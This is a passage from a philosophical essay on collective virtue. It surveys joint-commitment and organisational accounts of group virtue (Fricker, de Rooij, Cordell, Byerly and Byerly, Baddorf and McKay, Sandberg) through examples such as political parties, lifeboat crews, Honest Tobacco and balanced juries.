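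People can make joint commitments without saying so. Miyazono and Iizuka (2023), in *A group identification account of collective epistemic vices*, give the example of a poetry reading group. A member helps to commit the group to an interpretation just by not objecting to it in discussion. If she later rejects it as though the group had never settled on it, the others can complain. But she may say that she personally thinks it is wrong, because the commitment concerns what the group thinks. This is another way for a group to hold a view that few or none of its members hold.

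A party's executive works in much the same way. Once it has decided to campaign for a fuel tax, a member who denounces the tax in an interview can expect his colleagues to rebuke him. If he says he is speaking only for himself, they may still be annoyed, but he has not denied that the party supports the tax.

Joint commitment also gives Fricker an answer to the worry about group minds. Following Gilbert, she says that people who pool their wills produce an "as-if" group will and behave about as coherently as one person with the same goal. Velasquez objected that companies have only "as if" intentions. Fricker can accept this description of groups and still ask whether the people behind such a will, taken together, deserve praise. But anyone who thinks virtue requires a real will in the group itself will think Fricker has conceded a great deal.

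### Virtue by motive and virtue by skill

Fricker gives separate accounts of virtues of motive and virtues of skill, which share most of their conditions.

| Condition | Virtue of motive | Virtue of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits | The members, as members, jointly and under common knowledge | The same |
| What they commit to | The good end of the virtue | The end of the virtue, by way of a good method |
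| Why | Because the end is good | No particular reason needed |
| What the group must achieve | The end, reliably, over a suitable span of time and range of situations | The end, reliably |

Her example of a virtue of motive is a research team that commits itself to being thorough. The members agree to run their experiments one more time to be sure, and when one of them moves on to something else, the others ask him why. If the members are committed to thoroughness because it is good, and the team usually lives up to the commitment, then the team is thorough, even if none of its members is thorough in private life. A team can acquire a vice in the same way, for instance by jointly committing to present its findings as proven even if that means faking the data.

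Fricker's example of a virtue of skill is a night watch of four soldiers guarding a camp. Each faces a different direction, which is more reliable than having all four keep turning to look every way. They do this because they were trained to, and may never have considered doing anything else. Fricker thinks the watch is vigilant if it reliably notices the enemy, whatever its motives, because performance is all that anyone wants from a night watch. The following night, another watch tells jokes, plays cards and dozes off. It has the vice of negligence because it never commits to the goal of vigilance, and a watch that is not vigilant is negligent.

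Both accounts require a group's good conduct to come from its motive or skill rather than from luck, so Fricker does not count a debating society as virtuous if its members' prejudices happen to cancel out.

She does not discuss courage in detail, but her accounts extend easily to a lifeboat crew. On the skill account, the crew would be brave if it is committed to reaching ships in storms, uses a good method and usually succeeds. This account is too broad, because a crew of looters could meet these conditions. The motive account rules them out by requiring the crew to be committed to saving lives because saving lives is good.

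Joint commitment helps explain how groups face danger. A frightened crew member may go out in a storm partly because the others are relying on him and would be entitled to ask why he stayed behind. In the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that citizen soldiers who stand firm because they would be reproached for running away show something that closely resembles courage but is not quite the real thing. On Fricker's account, the crew as a whole can be brave even if some members have only this lesser kind of firmness.

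### Members who merely go along

According to de Rooij, Lahroodi considered an account based on joint commitment and rejected it, because people must be aware of their joint commitments but need not be aware of their virtues. Perhaps a modest person cannot even know she is modest. Fricker replies that the members need only know what they are committed to. The night watch knows it is supposed to look out for the enemy, but may never think of this as a virtue or know how reliable it is. De Rooij agrees, and notes that the church committee would probably describe its closed-mindedness as loyalty to doctrine.

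A more serious problem is that a joint commitment seems to require everyone to take part, whereas Fricker wants to allow that a group can have a virtue most of its members lack. Her solution is to distinguish members who bring a good motive of their own from "passengers", who merely go along.

In Fricker's example, some members of an appointments committee think the institution has not tried hard enough to give candidates equal opportunities, and they agree among themselves to do better. When the full committee meets, the others go along with the idea for broadly the right reasons, though they do not much care about it and would not have raised it. Fricker says that if the committee then reliably treats candidates equally, the whole committee has the virtue, but the members who took the lead deserve more credit.

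In another version of the example, everyone is a passenger. The institution already has thorough and effective procedures for equal opportunities, and members take on a commitment to them by joining the committee. They find the procedures a little laborious but follow them in the right spirit. Fricker thinks it would be churlish to deny that this committee is virtuous.

Some members do not even go along with the joint commitment, and Fricker calls them stowaways. Strictly speaking, a committee with a stowaway doesn't have the virtue, which belongs only to the members who share the commitment. This view is attractive when applied to vices, because someone who refuses to join in her colleagues' racist jokes takes no part in their collective vice and does not share the blame for it. Her refusal may also take courage, since her colleagues may ostracise her.

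The consequence for virtues is less attractive, since one sulking member would be enough to stop a party of a hundred thousand from being brave. Fricker could say that "the party was brave" loosely means "nearly all of the party was brave", but that is a claim about a set of members, not about the party itself.

In some cases, a joint commitment is hard to find. Baddorf and McKay imagine a company whose staff do not care about the environment but carefully follow a policy of checking for environmental damage and correcting it. They think the company is virtuous although its employees never jointly committed themselves to caring for the environment. Fricker could treat the employees as passengers, like the members of the second appointments committee. But if following a company's rules is enough to count as going along, joint commitment explains little of the company's virtue, which seems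 to come mostly from the rules.

Miyazono and Iizuka raise a similar difficulty about echo chambers, in which loosely connected people hear mainly from those who already agree with them. These people are very unlikely to have shown one another that they are willing to join forces in defending their beliefs against evidence. If an echo chamber is closed-minded as a group, something other than joint commitment must explain its closed-mindedness. This difficulty limits Fricker's account but does not refute it, and it matters little for political parties, which are organised groups.

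### Whether a group can decide to be virtuous

De Rooij argues that joint commitment makes virtues of motive too easy to acquire. He imagines a company called Healthy Tobacco, whose greedy executives have spent decades spreading misleading evidence about smoking. Its bad reputation begins to hurt its profits, so the executives hire a public relations firm, rename the company Honest Tobacco and decide to be open about the health risks. The firm warns them that displaying virtue for money is likely to backfire. They therefore jointly commit the company to honesty for its own sake, though each privately agrees only because honesty is good for business.

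Suppose the company is so efficient that it reliably does whatever it commits itself to. It then appears to meet all of Fricker's conditions, which would mean it became honest during a meeting. De Rooij thinks this cannot be right. He cites Hursthouse's remark that nobody can decide to become honest overnight, as one might decide to give up coffee at breakfast. On the Aristotelian view, people become virtuous by practising until they understand what a virtue requires and it becomes second nature to them. We admire them partly for this history. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and de Rooij argues that someone who got good dispositions from it would deserve much less praise than someone who had developed them over many years.

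Fricker has a reply that de Rooij does not fully answer. She describes her passengers as going along in the right spirit or for broadly the right reasons, whereas the tobacco executives act for money. De Rooij would presumably say that the executives, in that role, are committed to honesty for the right reason, and that their private reasons should not matter, since Fricker's account separates the two. But the example is then hard to imagine. If an executive adopts the commitment only for profit, it is unclear what makes it true that, as an executive, she values honesty for its own sake, since she could vote for a document that says so without valuing honesty in that way.

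The point about history also seems weaker for groups than for people. Suppose experienced journalists leave a dishonest newspaper and found an honest one, with careful rules for checking facts and correcting errors. We would want to see how it behaves before we trusted it. But if it never prints a lie, it would be odd to say that it wasn't honest in its first year because it hadn't practised long enough. De Rooij considers the possibility that a group's structure could give it a settled character at once, and he replies that such a group would deserve less praise. That may be true, but the group could still have the virtue.

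His other objection is that joint commitments are too easy to cancel. No executive at Honest Tobacco can withdraw alone, but they can all withdraw together. If honesty becomes expensive, they can meet again and drop it, and nobody will be entitled to complain, because they will all have agreed. A virtue is supposed to hold even when it is disadvantageous, so a company that would give up honesty as soon as lying became more profitable is not honest.

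Fricker agrees with that last claim, and in later work she tries to secure stability with the idea of an institution's ethos. As Kidd explains in *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* (2021), an ethos is to an institution what character is to a person. It is a set of connected motives and values that lasts over time and is counterfactually stable, meaning it would survive if circumstances were different. Fricker therefore denies that a company has ecological values if it would drop them as soon as they conflicted with profit. She also argues that joint commitment helps keep an ethos stable, because anyone who departs from it can expect a rebuke from the others.

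De Rooij answers that Fricker builds the ethos out of joint commitments, so the members can cancel it together like any other joint commitment. Rebukes can keep individuals to the commitment, but they have no force once everyone wants to abandon it. A company's charter or contracts might hold it to its values, but then the stability comes from those rather than from the joint commitment. He prefers to explain group character by how a group is organised.

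The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both think that a group's virtue must be stable. A virtue can be stable even if its owner could give it up. An honest person could decide tomorrow to start lying, but she is honest because she won't. Similarly, a group that could cancel its commitment may still have a virtue, but we need to explain why it would keep the commitment under pressure, and joint commitment alone does not explain this. The group's size also matters. Three executives can cancel a commitment over lunch, but a party's members would find it much harder to abandon a policy together if they had adopted it at a conference after months of argument.

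Byerly and Byerly make the related criticism that being committed to doing something is not the same as being disposed to do it. A researcher might tell a colleague, "You committed to being careful, but you don't seem interested in it." They add that Fricker's requirement of reliability does not solve this problem. Suppose a magician casts a protective spell on a glass whenever it falls. The glass reliably survives, but it is still fragile. Similarly, a party might keep every risky promise only because its coalition partner threatens to bring down the government if it doesn't. Such a party would be reliable, and perhaps sincerely committed, but it would not be disposed to keep its nerve.

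These objections mostly concern virtues of motive. De Rooij accepts that joint commitment can account for results-based virtues, because these need not be hard to acquire or stable in themselves. For example, a night watch can become vigilant on its first evening.

### Whether the virtue still belongs to individuals

The philosopher Sean Cordell accepts that Fricker's night watch is vigilant and that the dramatic society's committee is devoted to the society. But he thinks Fricker has found only commitments that individuals make in a role, and so has not shown that these virtues belong to the groups.

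Fricker correctly observes that the committee's attitude does not match what its members feel as private residents. But the obvious source of the committee's devotion is what these people are committed to as committee members, not their irritation about parking as residents. Her argument does not show that the committee's devotion is anything more than that commitment. Cordell in effect gives the same answer about the dramatic society that Fricker gave, on behalf of summativists, about the football team.

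Fricker also stresses that a committee member's role makes no sense without the committee. Cordell agrees, but he does not think this makes the commitment the group's rather than the member's. A relay runner cannot commit to running a good leg for her team unless teams, relay races and rules about the baton exist. But the commitment is still hers, and we can tell it apart from those of the other three runners.

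A defender of Fricker could reply that joint commitments are special because the four soldiers commit to one another to keep watch together, and none of them can withdraw alone. Cordell grants this but replies that, by Fricker's own standard, conduct is virtuous only if it happens because of a good motive or skill. The soldiers' commitments and training already explain why the watch stays alert, so a further trait of the watch would have nothing left to explain. Ordinary contracts strengthen his case. They also bind people in a way that neither party can undo alone, yet nobody thinks that a buyer and a seller create a third being who holds the contract.

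Fricker could answer that we praise the team first and its members only afterwards, if we learn that some contributed more than others. People do seem to talk about research teams this way, but that may only be because outsiders rarely know who did what.

Cordell himself holds that a group's virtue consists in the attitudes and motives its members have as members. In his example, a mountain rescue team is recognised for its courage, which he takes to be the courage its members have when acting as part of the team. A member might be timid at work and afraid of the dentist, yet go out reliably on a dangerous night because someone is missing and the team is going. She has team-directed courage, and if enough of the others have it too, the team's courage consists in nothing beyond this.

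This differs from simple summativism, on which the team's courage would depend on whether the rescuers are brave people in general. It also gives the group an important role, because the team's purpose and rules help determine what courage requires of its members. A rescuer who goes off alone in a blizzard against the leader's orders may show a kind of daring, but not what the team needs. Cordell thinks theories of individual virtue have paid too little attention to the group's role.

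He also thinks that talk of group traits can do harm. Suppose someone accuses a group of being sexist. To fix the problem, we need to know whether it lies in the group's rules and customs or in particular people. Some members may be actively maintaining sexist customs, while others ignore them, either because the customs make it hard to object or because they held sexist views before they joined. Still others may be fighting the customs, perhaps bravely. If we say only that the group is sexist, we risk treating all these people alike and attributing an attitude to a rule, which cannot have one.

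Fricker worries about the opposite mistake. In 1999 an official inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson found London's Metropolitan Police institutionally racist. It had examined how the force handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed by white youths in 1993. The head of the force had warned beforehand that the public would take this finding to mean that most officers went about their work with racism in their minds. But the report defined institutional racism as a collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, which can come about through thoughtlessness and unwitting prejudice. Someone who considers only individuals might interview the officers, find few open racists and conclude that nothing was wrong.

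Both worries are reasonable, and they are compatible. Cordell agrees that we must examine a group's rules and customs as well as its members, and Fricker's distinction between leaders, passengers and stowaways helps us work out who did what. The claim that "the force is racist" may be a good starting point for an investigation, but it is a poor conclusion.

### What counts as an individual

Much of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "individual". Fricker denies that the committee's devotion reduces to that of individuals, by which she means people considered apart from the committee, while Cordell says that it does reduce but includes people acting as committee members. They could agree on every fact about the dramatic society, including who resents the parking and who votes to save the society, and still disagree about whether the committee's devotion reduces to that of individuals.

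In *Collective Virtue*, Byerly and Byerly point out that summativism can be false in two ways. Group virtue might depend on traits that members can have only because the group exists, such as a rescuer's team-directed courage, or it might be a trait of the group itself. Fricker's examples support only the claim about members, which Cordell accepts. Byerly and Byerly think this claim is enough to show that collective virtues exist. Cordell disagrees, but their dispute is largely about what to call a "collective virtue".

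Joint commitment accounts explain a group's virtue by what its members commit to in their roles within the group. They therefore cannot show that a group could be brave if its members lacked courage both in those roles and in private. If a political party has courage beyond what its members commit to in their roles, that courage must come from something other than their attitudes.

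## Group virtue as a feature of how the group is organised

If a party has courage that does not come from its members' attitudes, that courage most likely comes from its organisation, meaning its customs, rules and ways of making decisions. Several philosophers have defended views of this kind, and they differ mainly over how much the organisation has to do before it counts as virtuous.

### Shared practices

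Donald Beggs gives the least demanding account. In his 2003 article, he argues that a group is a moral agent if it has ways of deliberating and deciding and its members have solidarity, meaning roughly that they care what happens to one another. He calls a group with procedures but no solidarity "empty", and a group with solidarity but no procedures "blind". His account is meant for informal groups as much as institutions, and he thinks a group can have virtues even if it has no defined goal.

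Aristotle held that people become virtuous through habits. Beggs thinks a group's equivalent of these habits is its practices, the shared ways of doing things that shape what members do without anyone having to aim at the overall pattern. He treats these practices as the counterpart of a person's dispositions.

Beggs's example is a quilting group of elderly middle-class women who regularly do charity work. They could raise money for an expensive hospice just outside town, which would help people much like themselves. Instead, they decide it would be more satisfying to help people with AIDS in the inner city, perhaps because they have seen celebrities wearing red ribbons on Oscar night. This goes well, they do it again, and in time it becomes a normal part of the group's work. Beggs says the group now has the virtue of "radical tolerance", even if no member has feelings that would lead her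 to do such things on her own.

This is a believable story about how groups change. A party might become frank with voters in the same way, because it once admitted what a policy would cost, survived the election, and copied the old manifesto for the next one. But the quilters seem to have acquired a good habit and not yet a virtue. If the celebrities had worn ribbons for a donkey sanctuary, the group might have raised money for that instead, and nothing Beggs describes would have led it to notice that other people needed the money more.

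### Group dispositions

In *Collective Virtue*, Byerly and Byerly argue that a group has a virtue to the extent that it is disposed to behave, in the right circumstances, in ways characteristic of that virtue. They count forming beliefs and doing things for their own sake as behaviour, so the definition can include motives where a virtue needs them. Their main example is a cautious research team. When two theories explain the data equally well, the team tends to accept the one that claims less, and it avoids relying on poorly supported results.

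On this definition, a group's bravery comes in degrees, unlike a joint commitment, which people have either made or not. The definition also doesn't require success. Byerly and Byerly point out that we often explain a team's success by its caution, which would explain nothing if being cautious partly meant succeeding. They imagine a careful researcher who is nearly always wrong because a demon manipulates his evidence, but who is as cautious as he would be without the demon. Similarly, a lifeboat crew that puts to sea in every storm could be brave even if its engine always failed.

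Byerly and Byerly offer a second definition for readers who find dispositions of groups mysterious. On this definition, a group has a virtue to the extent that its members, as members, are disposed to behave in the ways characteristic of that virtue. This is close to Sean Cordell's view that a rescue team's courage is the courage its members have when acting for the team. But Byerly and Byerly have an argument that, if it works, makes the second definition unnecessary.

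The argument starts from the fact that a cautious team can replace a member and stay cautious. Suppose we want to explain why the team did not exaggerate its latest finding. A good explanation should normally cite a fact without which the thing explained would not have happened. The team's caution meets this standard, because a less cautious team might well have exaggerated. The habits of its particular members meet it less well, because the team would probably still have been cautious with different members who had different habits. So the team's caution explains something that the facts about its members do not, which gives us reason to think that the caution belongs to the team.

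The test counts against explanations that depend on particular people, but not against the explanation that enough of the members, whoever they were, were careful at work. This explanation could also have stayed true through a change of staff, and if it had been false the team might have exaggerated. To decide between the two explanations, we would have to know why the replacements turn out cautious. If the team hires cautious people, its caution still comes from them, but if careless newcomers become careful within a month because a colleague has to repeat every analysis before the team publishes it, the team has a source of caution that its members did not bring with them.

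Anita Konzelmann Ziv has raised a different worry, that an institution deserves no special credit for doing its duty, since that is what people set it up to do. Byerly and Byerly answer that an institution can exist and fail at its purpose, just as a person can. They also mention Philippa Foot's idea that virtues help with what is generally difficult for a kind of thing, even if a particular member finds it easy. Most parties find it hard to keep an unpopular policy when the polls are bad. A party that finds it easy because it is well organised could still deserve credit for keeping the policy.

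### How a group can hold a value

De Rooij thinks that a group has a virtue when it is organised so that it functions as a virtuous agent would. He applies functionalism to character and sets three requirements for virtues that involve motives: the trait must be stable, the group must act from good motives, and the group must be responsible for having formed the trait over time. Stability without good motives is not enough. A debating society whose director admits members so that their prejudices always balance would be reliably neutral, but nothing in the society aims at fairness.

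For a functionalist, a motive is a state that represents how things ought to be and moves the agent to make them that way. Honest Tobacco, the cigarette company that adopted honesty to protect its profits, would have an honest motive if it used honesty as a standard for accepting and rejecting proposals. The people who carry out a decision need not all share its motive. If IKEA adopts environmental values and announces a recycling scheme, the warehouse workers who sort the cardboard may not care about the environment at all. De Rooij says the scheme can still be virtuously motivated, because that depends on why the company authorised it.

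A group that has adopted a value can have a good motive and still fail to act on it. De Rooij cites Boudewijn de Bruin, who studied the global financial crisis and found that financial firms deserved blame for failing to put their motives into practice, not for the motives themselves. To avoid this, a group has to build the value into the way it works. A party that wants to be honest with voters about what its policies will cost, for example, could do this in several ways.

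| Device | What it does | What the party might do |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Makes the value binding and slow to change | Require a costed manifesto in its constitution |
| Decision rules | Make the value a test for new proposals | Bar the executive from adopting a policy before it has seen the costs |
| Oversight | Gives someone outside the leadership the job of objecting | Appoint an independent panel that publishes its disagreements |
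| Incentives | Make it costly for individuals to depart from the value | Withdraw funding from candidates who hide the costs |
| Routines | Turn the value into something staff do without being told | Put the cost in the first paragraph of every press release |

Some of these devices have legal force. De Rooij notes that Dutch law requires certain organisations to state their objectives in their articles of association, and that executives who act against those objectives can be sued. Changing the articles takes time and money, and usually the agreement of people other than the executives. A value written into the articles is therefore harder to drop than a joint commitment.

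Procedures can also make a group careful without requiring unusual care from anyone in it. *Three models for collective intellectual virtues* (De Ridder, 2022) describes the Mathematical Tables Project, which ran in the United States from 1938 to 1948, before electronic computers were available. Mathematicians broke complex functions down into simple arithmetic, and up to 450 previously unemployed people did the sums. The project used six to eight different procedures to check each calculation.

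Culture is harder to put in a rulebook. De Ridder retells the biologist Richard Dawkins's story about a senior Oxford zoologist who had taught for years that the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, was an illusion. After a visiting American gave a lecture proving that it was real, the zoologist shook the visitor's hand, thanked him and said he had been wrong for fifteen years. The department applauded. De Ridder thinks that people who witness such a moment, or keep hearing about it, will try to live up to it. He leaves open whether features like these are virtues of the group.

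Miranda Fricker objects that people who serve a good cause for a bonus do not act in the right spirit. De Rooij replies that only the group's motives matter, and that in theory a group made up entirely of vicious people could have a stable virtue. This reply seems right about the warehouse workers but less plausible for the people at the top. If Honest Tobacco's executives are honest only because of bonuses they set themselves, the company's honesty will last only as long as it suits them. Incentives make a value secure only if the people they influence cannot easily change them. A charter or an independent panel can help prevent such changes.

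Routines also matter to the requirement that the group has formed its own trait. In organisational research, a routine is a recurrent pattern of activity that a group adjusts in response to results. De Rooij thinks that routines do for a group what habits do for a person. If a company settles on fair hiring after a long history of sexism, its routine is evidence that it has learned something. Groups can also develop bad routines. He cites a study by Ronald Sims and Johannes Brinkmann of Enron, which had a thorough ethics code and a large corporate citizenship programme. Its employees gradually got used to breaking norms, until fraud became a routine. Enron had several of the devices in the table, so we can't judge a group's values from its documents.

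De Rooij allows that a group without this history could meet the other two requirements. It would still be disposed to act well from good motives but would deserve less praise. So his requirement of responsibility seems to be a condition for full credit, not for having the disposition. A party that merely inherits its founders' rule against dropping policies under pressure deserves little credit for it, but one that has lost elections because of the rule, debated it and kept it deserves much more.

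### Imitating individual virtues

De Rooij's account depends on functionalism, and many philosophers doubt that a virtue is only a matter of what a state does. Baddorf and McKay propose imitationism, an account meant to work even if those doubts are justified. On their view, a group has a virtue if it has a reasonably broad and stable disposition that imitates an individual virtue in both function and content.

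An organisation imitates the function of courage if it can work out correctly what to do in danger and then do it, as courage enables a person to do. It imitates the content of courage if it has states directed at danger, as a courageous person does. Baddorf and McKay think a group can have such states without having a mind. The Biden administration's official stance on immigration, for example, could have the same content as a set of beliefs held by a person.

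Baddorf and McKay argue that most philosophers who think only conscious states can be about anything still accept that other things can have content in a derivative way. The written sentence "All men are mortal" is about the same thing as the thought, though ink is not conscious. An unconscious prejudice is also about the people it is against, which may be part of what makes it a vice. So they can accept that human courage and compassion involve feelings, and still say that a group's version is close enough to count.

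The right content is not enough. A diary that says "I will not give in to fear" is not brave, because it lacks the function: nothing in it changes when danger arrives. A party's statement that it will keep the fuel tax despite the forecast also has the right content, but it imitates courage only if the party acts on it, for instance by refusing to let frightened candidates rewrite the policy. Imitationism is plausible because it requires both content and function.

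Baddorf and McKay illustrate the view by changing Beggs's example. In their version, each quilter wants the group to help the people who are worst off, and they all press the committee that picks the charities to choose accordingly. The group is compassionate because it now selects charities on the grounds that they help the worst off. Its members are compassionate too, but that alone would not make the group compassionate, since each of them could be kind elsewhere and leave her compassion out of the group's work. Beggs's original group might also have come to select charities for this reason, but he does not require it.

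### The company that polluted a river

In Kendy Hess's 2014 version of the Acme case, a manufacturer's new line of steel additives pollutes a river even though its employees are committed to protecting the environment. One employee asks three departments for proposals, and a second picks one and trims the cost. Others then improve the handling of materials, the efficiency of the process and the safety of the workers. Another switches to chemicals that are available nationwide, and someone else cuts the cost again. Each change is sensible by itself, but together they produce a steady discharge into the river that nobody intended and perhaps nobody was in a position to foresee.

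Baddorf and McKay conclude that Acme is careless about the environment, although none of its employees or owners need be. An audience at the University of Rochester objected that the pollution might be a fluke. If the last employee had left the plan alone, perhaps the river would have stayed clean, and a vice is supposed to be more stable than that. Baddorf and McKay answer that most careless drivers get home safely on any given trip, and that those who crash might easily have avoided it by taking another road. These drivers are careless because of how they drive. Acme is likewise careless because it makes decisions in a way that ignores environmental effects unless they are obvious.

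This is a good answer, but it shows only that groups can have one kind of vice. Carelessness is unusually easy for a group to have, because a company is careless if it merely lacks a procedure for noticing damage. Courage and compassion require something to be present, and a company that has such a procedure does not necessarily care.

The reverse case, in which indifferent employees follow a company policy of finding and correcting damage, is therefore more important. Someone who traces all group virtue to members will point to whoever wrote the policy. But if those people retired long ago, and the present staff follow the policy much as they follow the fire drill, no current member's concern for rivers explains why the company keeps its river clean. If the company has a virtue, it must lie in how the company works, but the company may have no virtue and only be well designed.

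### Cordell's dilemma

Cordell raises this doubt as a dilemma for Beggs, and Baddorf and McKay adapt it to accounts like their own. The dilemma depends on whether having a virtue requires being able to reflect on its value.

If a virtue requires the ability to evaluate one's own conduct, Beggs's quilting group does not have the virtue of radical tolerance. A tolerant woman can notice that she has acted well, see why, and try to become more tolerant, though she need not do this often or think of it as tolerance. The group cannot do this, because the value of radical tolerance never comes up in its deliberations and a practice cannot evaluate anything.

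If virtue requires no such reflection, Beggs could adopt Julia Driver's results-based view and say that the quilters' practice is a virtue because it tends to do good. But then the group does not need to be an agent, because the practice would do just as much good if outsiders had engineered it or economic conditions had produced it. Cordell thinks that a character trait has to involve acting for reasons, which separates it from a compulsion. He adds that if we want more groups to behave like the quilters, individuals will have to bring this about, so we may as well attribute the virtue to them.

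Baddorf and McKay think both halves of the dilemma fail. They answer the claim that a virtue without reflection needs no agent by arguing that agency comes in degrees. They imagine a spectrum with the sharpness of a knife at one end and fully human virtue at the other. Groups may fall short of the human end but still be much closer to it than to the knife, because their states work like beliefs and desires and are about the same things. They add that we respond to groups as we do to people with characters, for instance by feeling ashamed of belonging to a vicious group.

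The appeal to shame is weak, since people can be ashamed of a shabby house. Comparing how the knife and the company work gives a better argument. A knife's sharpness does not depend on anything the knife does, whereas in the reverse case the company finds damage, treats it as a reason to change its methods, and changes them. This looks like agency, even if no one asks whether environmental care is a virtue. But a dog that stands its ground against an intruder is also an agent, though it has never thought about bravery, and we do not usually give dogs moral credit. The reply therefore shows that a group can be an agent with a good trait, but it remains doubtful whether that trait is a virtue in the moral sense.

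Baddorf and McKay answer the claim that groups cannot reflect by arguing that a member's reflection can count as the group's. Suppose our party loses an election over the fuel tax and appoints a commission to ask whether it was right to keep its word. The commission decides that it was, and the party conference then makes it harder to drop a policy before polling day. The commission's members did the thinking, but the party gave them the task and turned their answer into a rule. Baddorf and McKay argue that the group is not redundant, because its other members, its bylaws and even its computer systems supply other parts of the virtue. One reviewer suggested that this would give the group a mind, but Baddorf and McKay suspect that the group would only be using a member's mind.

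Schwengerer gives some support to this reply in *Collective Vice and Collective Self-Knowledge*, where he argues that groups can learn about their own intellectual vices and that this knowledge seems to be the first step towards changing them on purpose. If a group can discover that it is closed-minded, it could presumably also discover that it is firm under pressure and decide to remain so.

Cordell could answer that the members of the commission value firmness in their role as members, so the virtue is theirs. When they all reach the same conclusion, this is hard to dispute. But the reflection might be divided among committees. One might establish that the party kept its promise, another that voters had relied on it, and a third that dropping the policy would have betrayed them. The party's rules could then commit it to valuing its firmness before any one person had put the findings together.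 This counts as reflection only if a process that performs the same function as reflection is close enough to it. Baddorf and McKay wanted to avoid relying on functionalism about virtue, but they need something very like it here.

So the dilemma is a serious problem for Beggs's quilters and a smaller one for groups that review their own conduct. A party that asks whether its stubbornness is worthwhile, and can change its rules in response, has a better claim to courage than a party that never asks, though the second party's stubbornness may still be a useful habit.

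Baddorf and McKay give practical reasons for calling such a party virtuous, rather than saying only that it has good structural features. We admire a government for its justice and despise a charity that keeps drifting from its mission, and these attitudes make more sense if groups have characters. People also care more about belonging to a virtuous organisation than about belonging to one with beneficial features. A group that wants to improve can first decide what kind of group it should be, then work out which combination of rules and people would achieve that. These are good reasons to find the idea of group virtue useful, but they do not show that it is true. Cordell worries that the idea can hide who is responsible for a group's sexism, which is a practical reason against using it.

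### Virtues only groups can have

So far the test of a group's virtue has been how closely it resembles a person's. Byerly and Byerly give a simple method for finding such resemblances: take a definition of an individual virtue and replace the individual with a group. If intellectual humility is an unusual lack of concern about being well regarded, then an intellectually humble university cares unusually little about being well regarded.

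They think the recipe fails for at least two virtues. One is self-regulation, by which a group holds its members to its own standards. The other is solidarity, which a group has to the extent that its members are disposed to empathise and unite with one another. No individual can have either, because an individual has no members. De Ridder suggests another such virtue, a group's ability to get its members to see things from one another's point of view. He relies on Michael Hannon, who cites evidence that diverse groups can develop this understanding when they deliberate in the right conditions.

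Solidarity is compatible with Cordell's view, since it consists of how members are disposed to treat one another. Self-regulation is more plausibly a trait of the group itself, because it depends partly on rules and penalties. But a criminal gang can have both solidarity and strict discipline, so presumably these traits are virtues only when they serve a decent end.

Solidarity and discipline matter for group courage in particular, because a party that loses its nerve tends to split, as each candidate tries to save his own seat by disowning the policy. By helping to hold the party together, these traits do some of what steadiness does for a frightened person who might otherwise run away. A party could have this part of courage to a high degree even if few of its members were individually steady, as long as they were unwilling to let one another down.

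Astola (2021), in *Do Collective Epistemic Virtues have to be Scaled-Up Individual Virtues?*, questions the habit of comparing groups with people and proposes that group virtues may not be versions of individual virtues. Defenders and critics of group virtue have mostly argued over whether groups can have such versions, for example by looking for a group motive beyond the members' own motives. Astola proposes that the plausibility of the alternative depends on what makes any trait a virtue. Group virtues need not resemble individual ones if good results are enough, but they probably must if a virtue has to express an admirable motive. Astola's dissertation, *Collective virtues*, stays closer to the usual comparison, arguing that creative organisations meet every element of a broadly Aristotelian definition of creativity at the group level.

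Baddorf and McKay also allow for "alien" virtues that are little like human virtues, provided that they share the same formal features. This is hard to reconcile with their theory, because if a trait has neither the function nor the subject matter of any human virtue, it is hard to say what it imitates. We would need some other test to count it as a virtue, such as its effects, and that test might also work for ordinary group virtues.

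### Whole civilisations

Anders Sandberg extends the idea to humanity as a whole. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, he defines a civilisational virtue as an acquired trait of a civilisation that produces good outcomes or is good in itself. He builds on the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares humanity to an adolescent gaining power faster than wisdom.

Patience is one of Sandberg's clearer examples. A patient civilisation leaves some resources unused and starts projects that will pay off only in the remote future. A person's patience is relative to a human lifespan, but a civilisation's may leave everyone now alive worse off, so it is not simply human patience on a larger scale. Peace is another example. A properly peaceful civilisation settles its conflicts without violence, so Sandberg would not call a totalitarian world virtuous just because it had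 no wars.

He also considers courage, which he treats as handling risk with good judgement. To be courageous, a civilisation would have to know that it could end and what might end it, have some view of why its survival matters, and act accordingly.

One objection is that history follows general laws whatever individuals intend, just as the pressure of a gas does not depend on the path of any one molecule. If so, humanity deserves neither praise nor blame for how it behaves. Sandberg replies, following Karl Popper, that new ideas change history and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Small events can also have very large effects. The institutions created at Bretton Woods in 1944 shaped the world economy for decades, and they depended on which people met there and on a fair amount of chance. This is a good reply to the claim that history is fixed, but it does not show that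 humanity makes choices, because small events can also have large effects in things that make no choices, such as avalanches.

Sandberg sees that agency is the main difficulty. He thinks a market is not virtuous merely because selfish trading makes people richer, since the market does not reflect on what it does. He says Beggs would have to call it virtuous, but this seems unfair to Beggs, who requires solidarity and ways of making decisions. Humanity does poorly by the same standard. Sandberg calls its present capacity for autonomy questionable, because states answer to no common authority, though he expects it to grow as global coordination improves. He points to successes such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. For now, it makes more sense to credit the governments and institutions that negotiated the treaty than to credit humanity as a whole.

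## Good decisions from groups of flawed members

In the reversed Acme case, the employees did not care about the river, but they followed a policy written to protect it. Some groups behave well even without such a policy. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Miranda Fricker describes a debating society whose members are all thoroughly prejudiced. Their prejudices are opposed and equally strong, so they cancel out in debate, and the society as a whole is neutral.

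Fricker calls this an "invisible hand" case. The members' prejudices fully explain the society's neutrality, but it is not a sum of neutral contributions, because no member makes a neutral contribution. She then imagines a jury of the same kind. If a few jurors were fair-minded, she could accept that the jury was too. If none were, she thinks the jury would have only a "shadow" version of the virtue, because its verdict would not come from any sensitivity to fairness. We could loosely call it fair-minded, but it would deserve no credit.

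### A jury that is balanced by design

Baddorf and McKay agree that a lucky balance is not a virtue, but they point out that the balance need not be lucky. Suppose a legal system reliably forms juries from people with such varied backgrounds that their biases tend to cancel out. When one juror ignores evidence because it does not suit her, another with the opposite bias brings it up. Baddorf and McKay count this as a group virtue, although no juror has committed to being fair. They suspect that the adversarial jury selection used in the United States may be designed to have this effect, but they take no position on how well it works.

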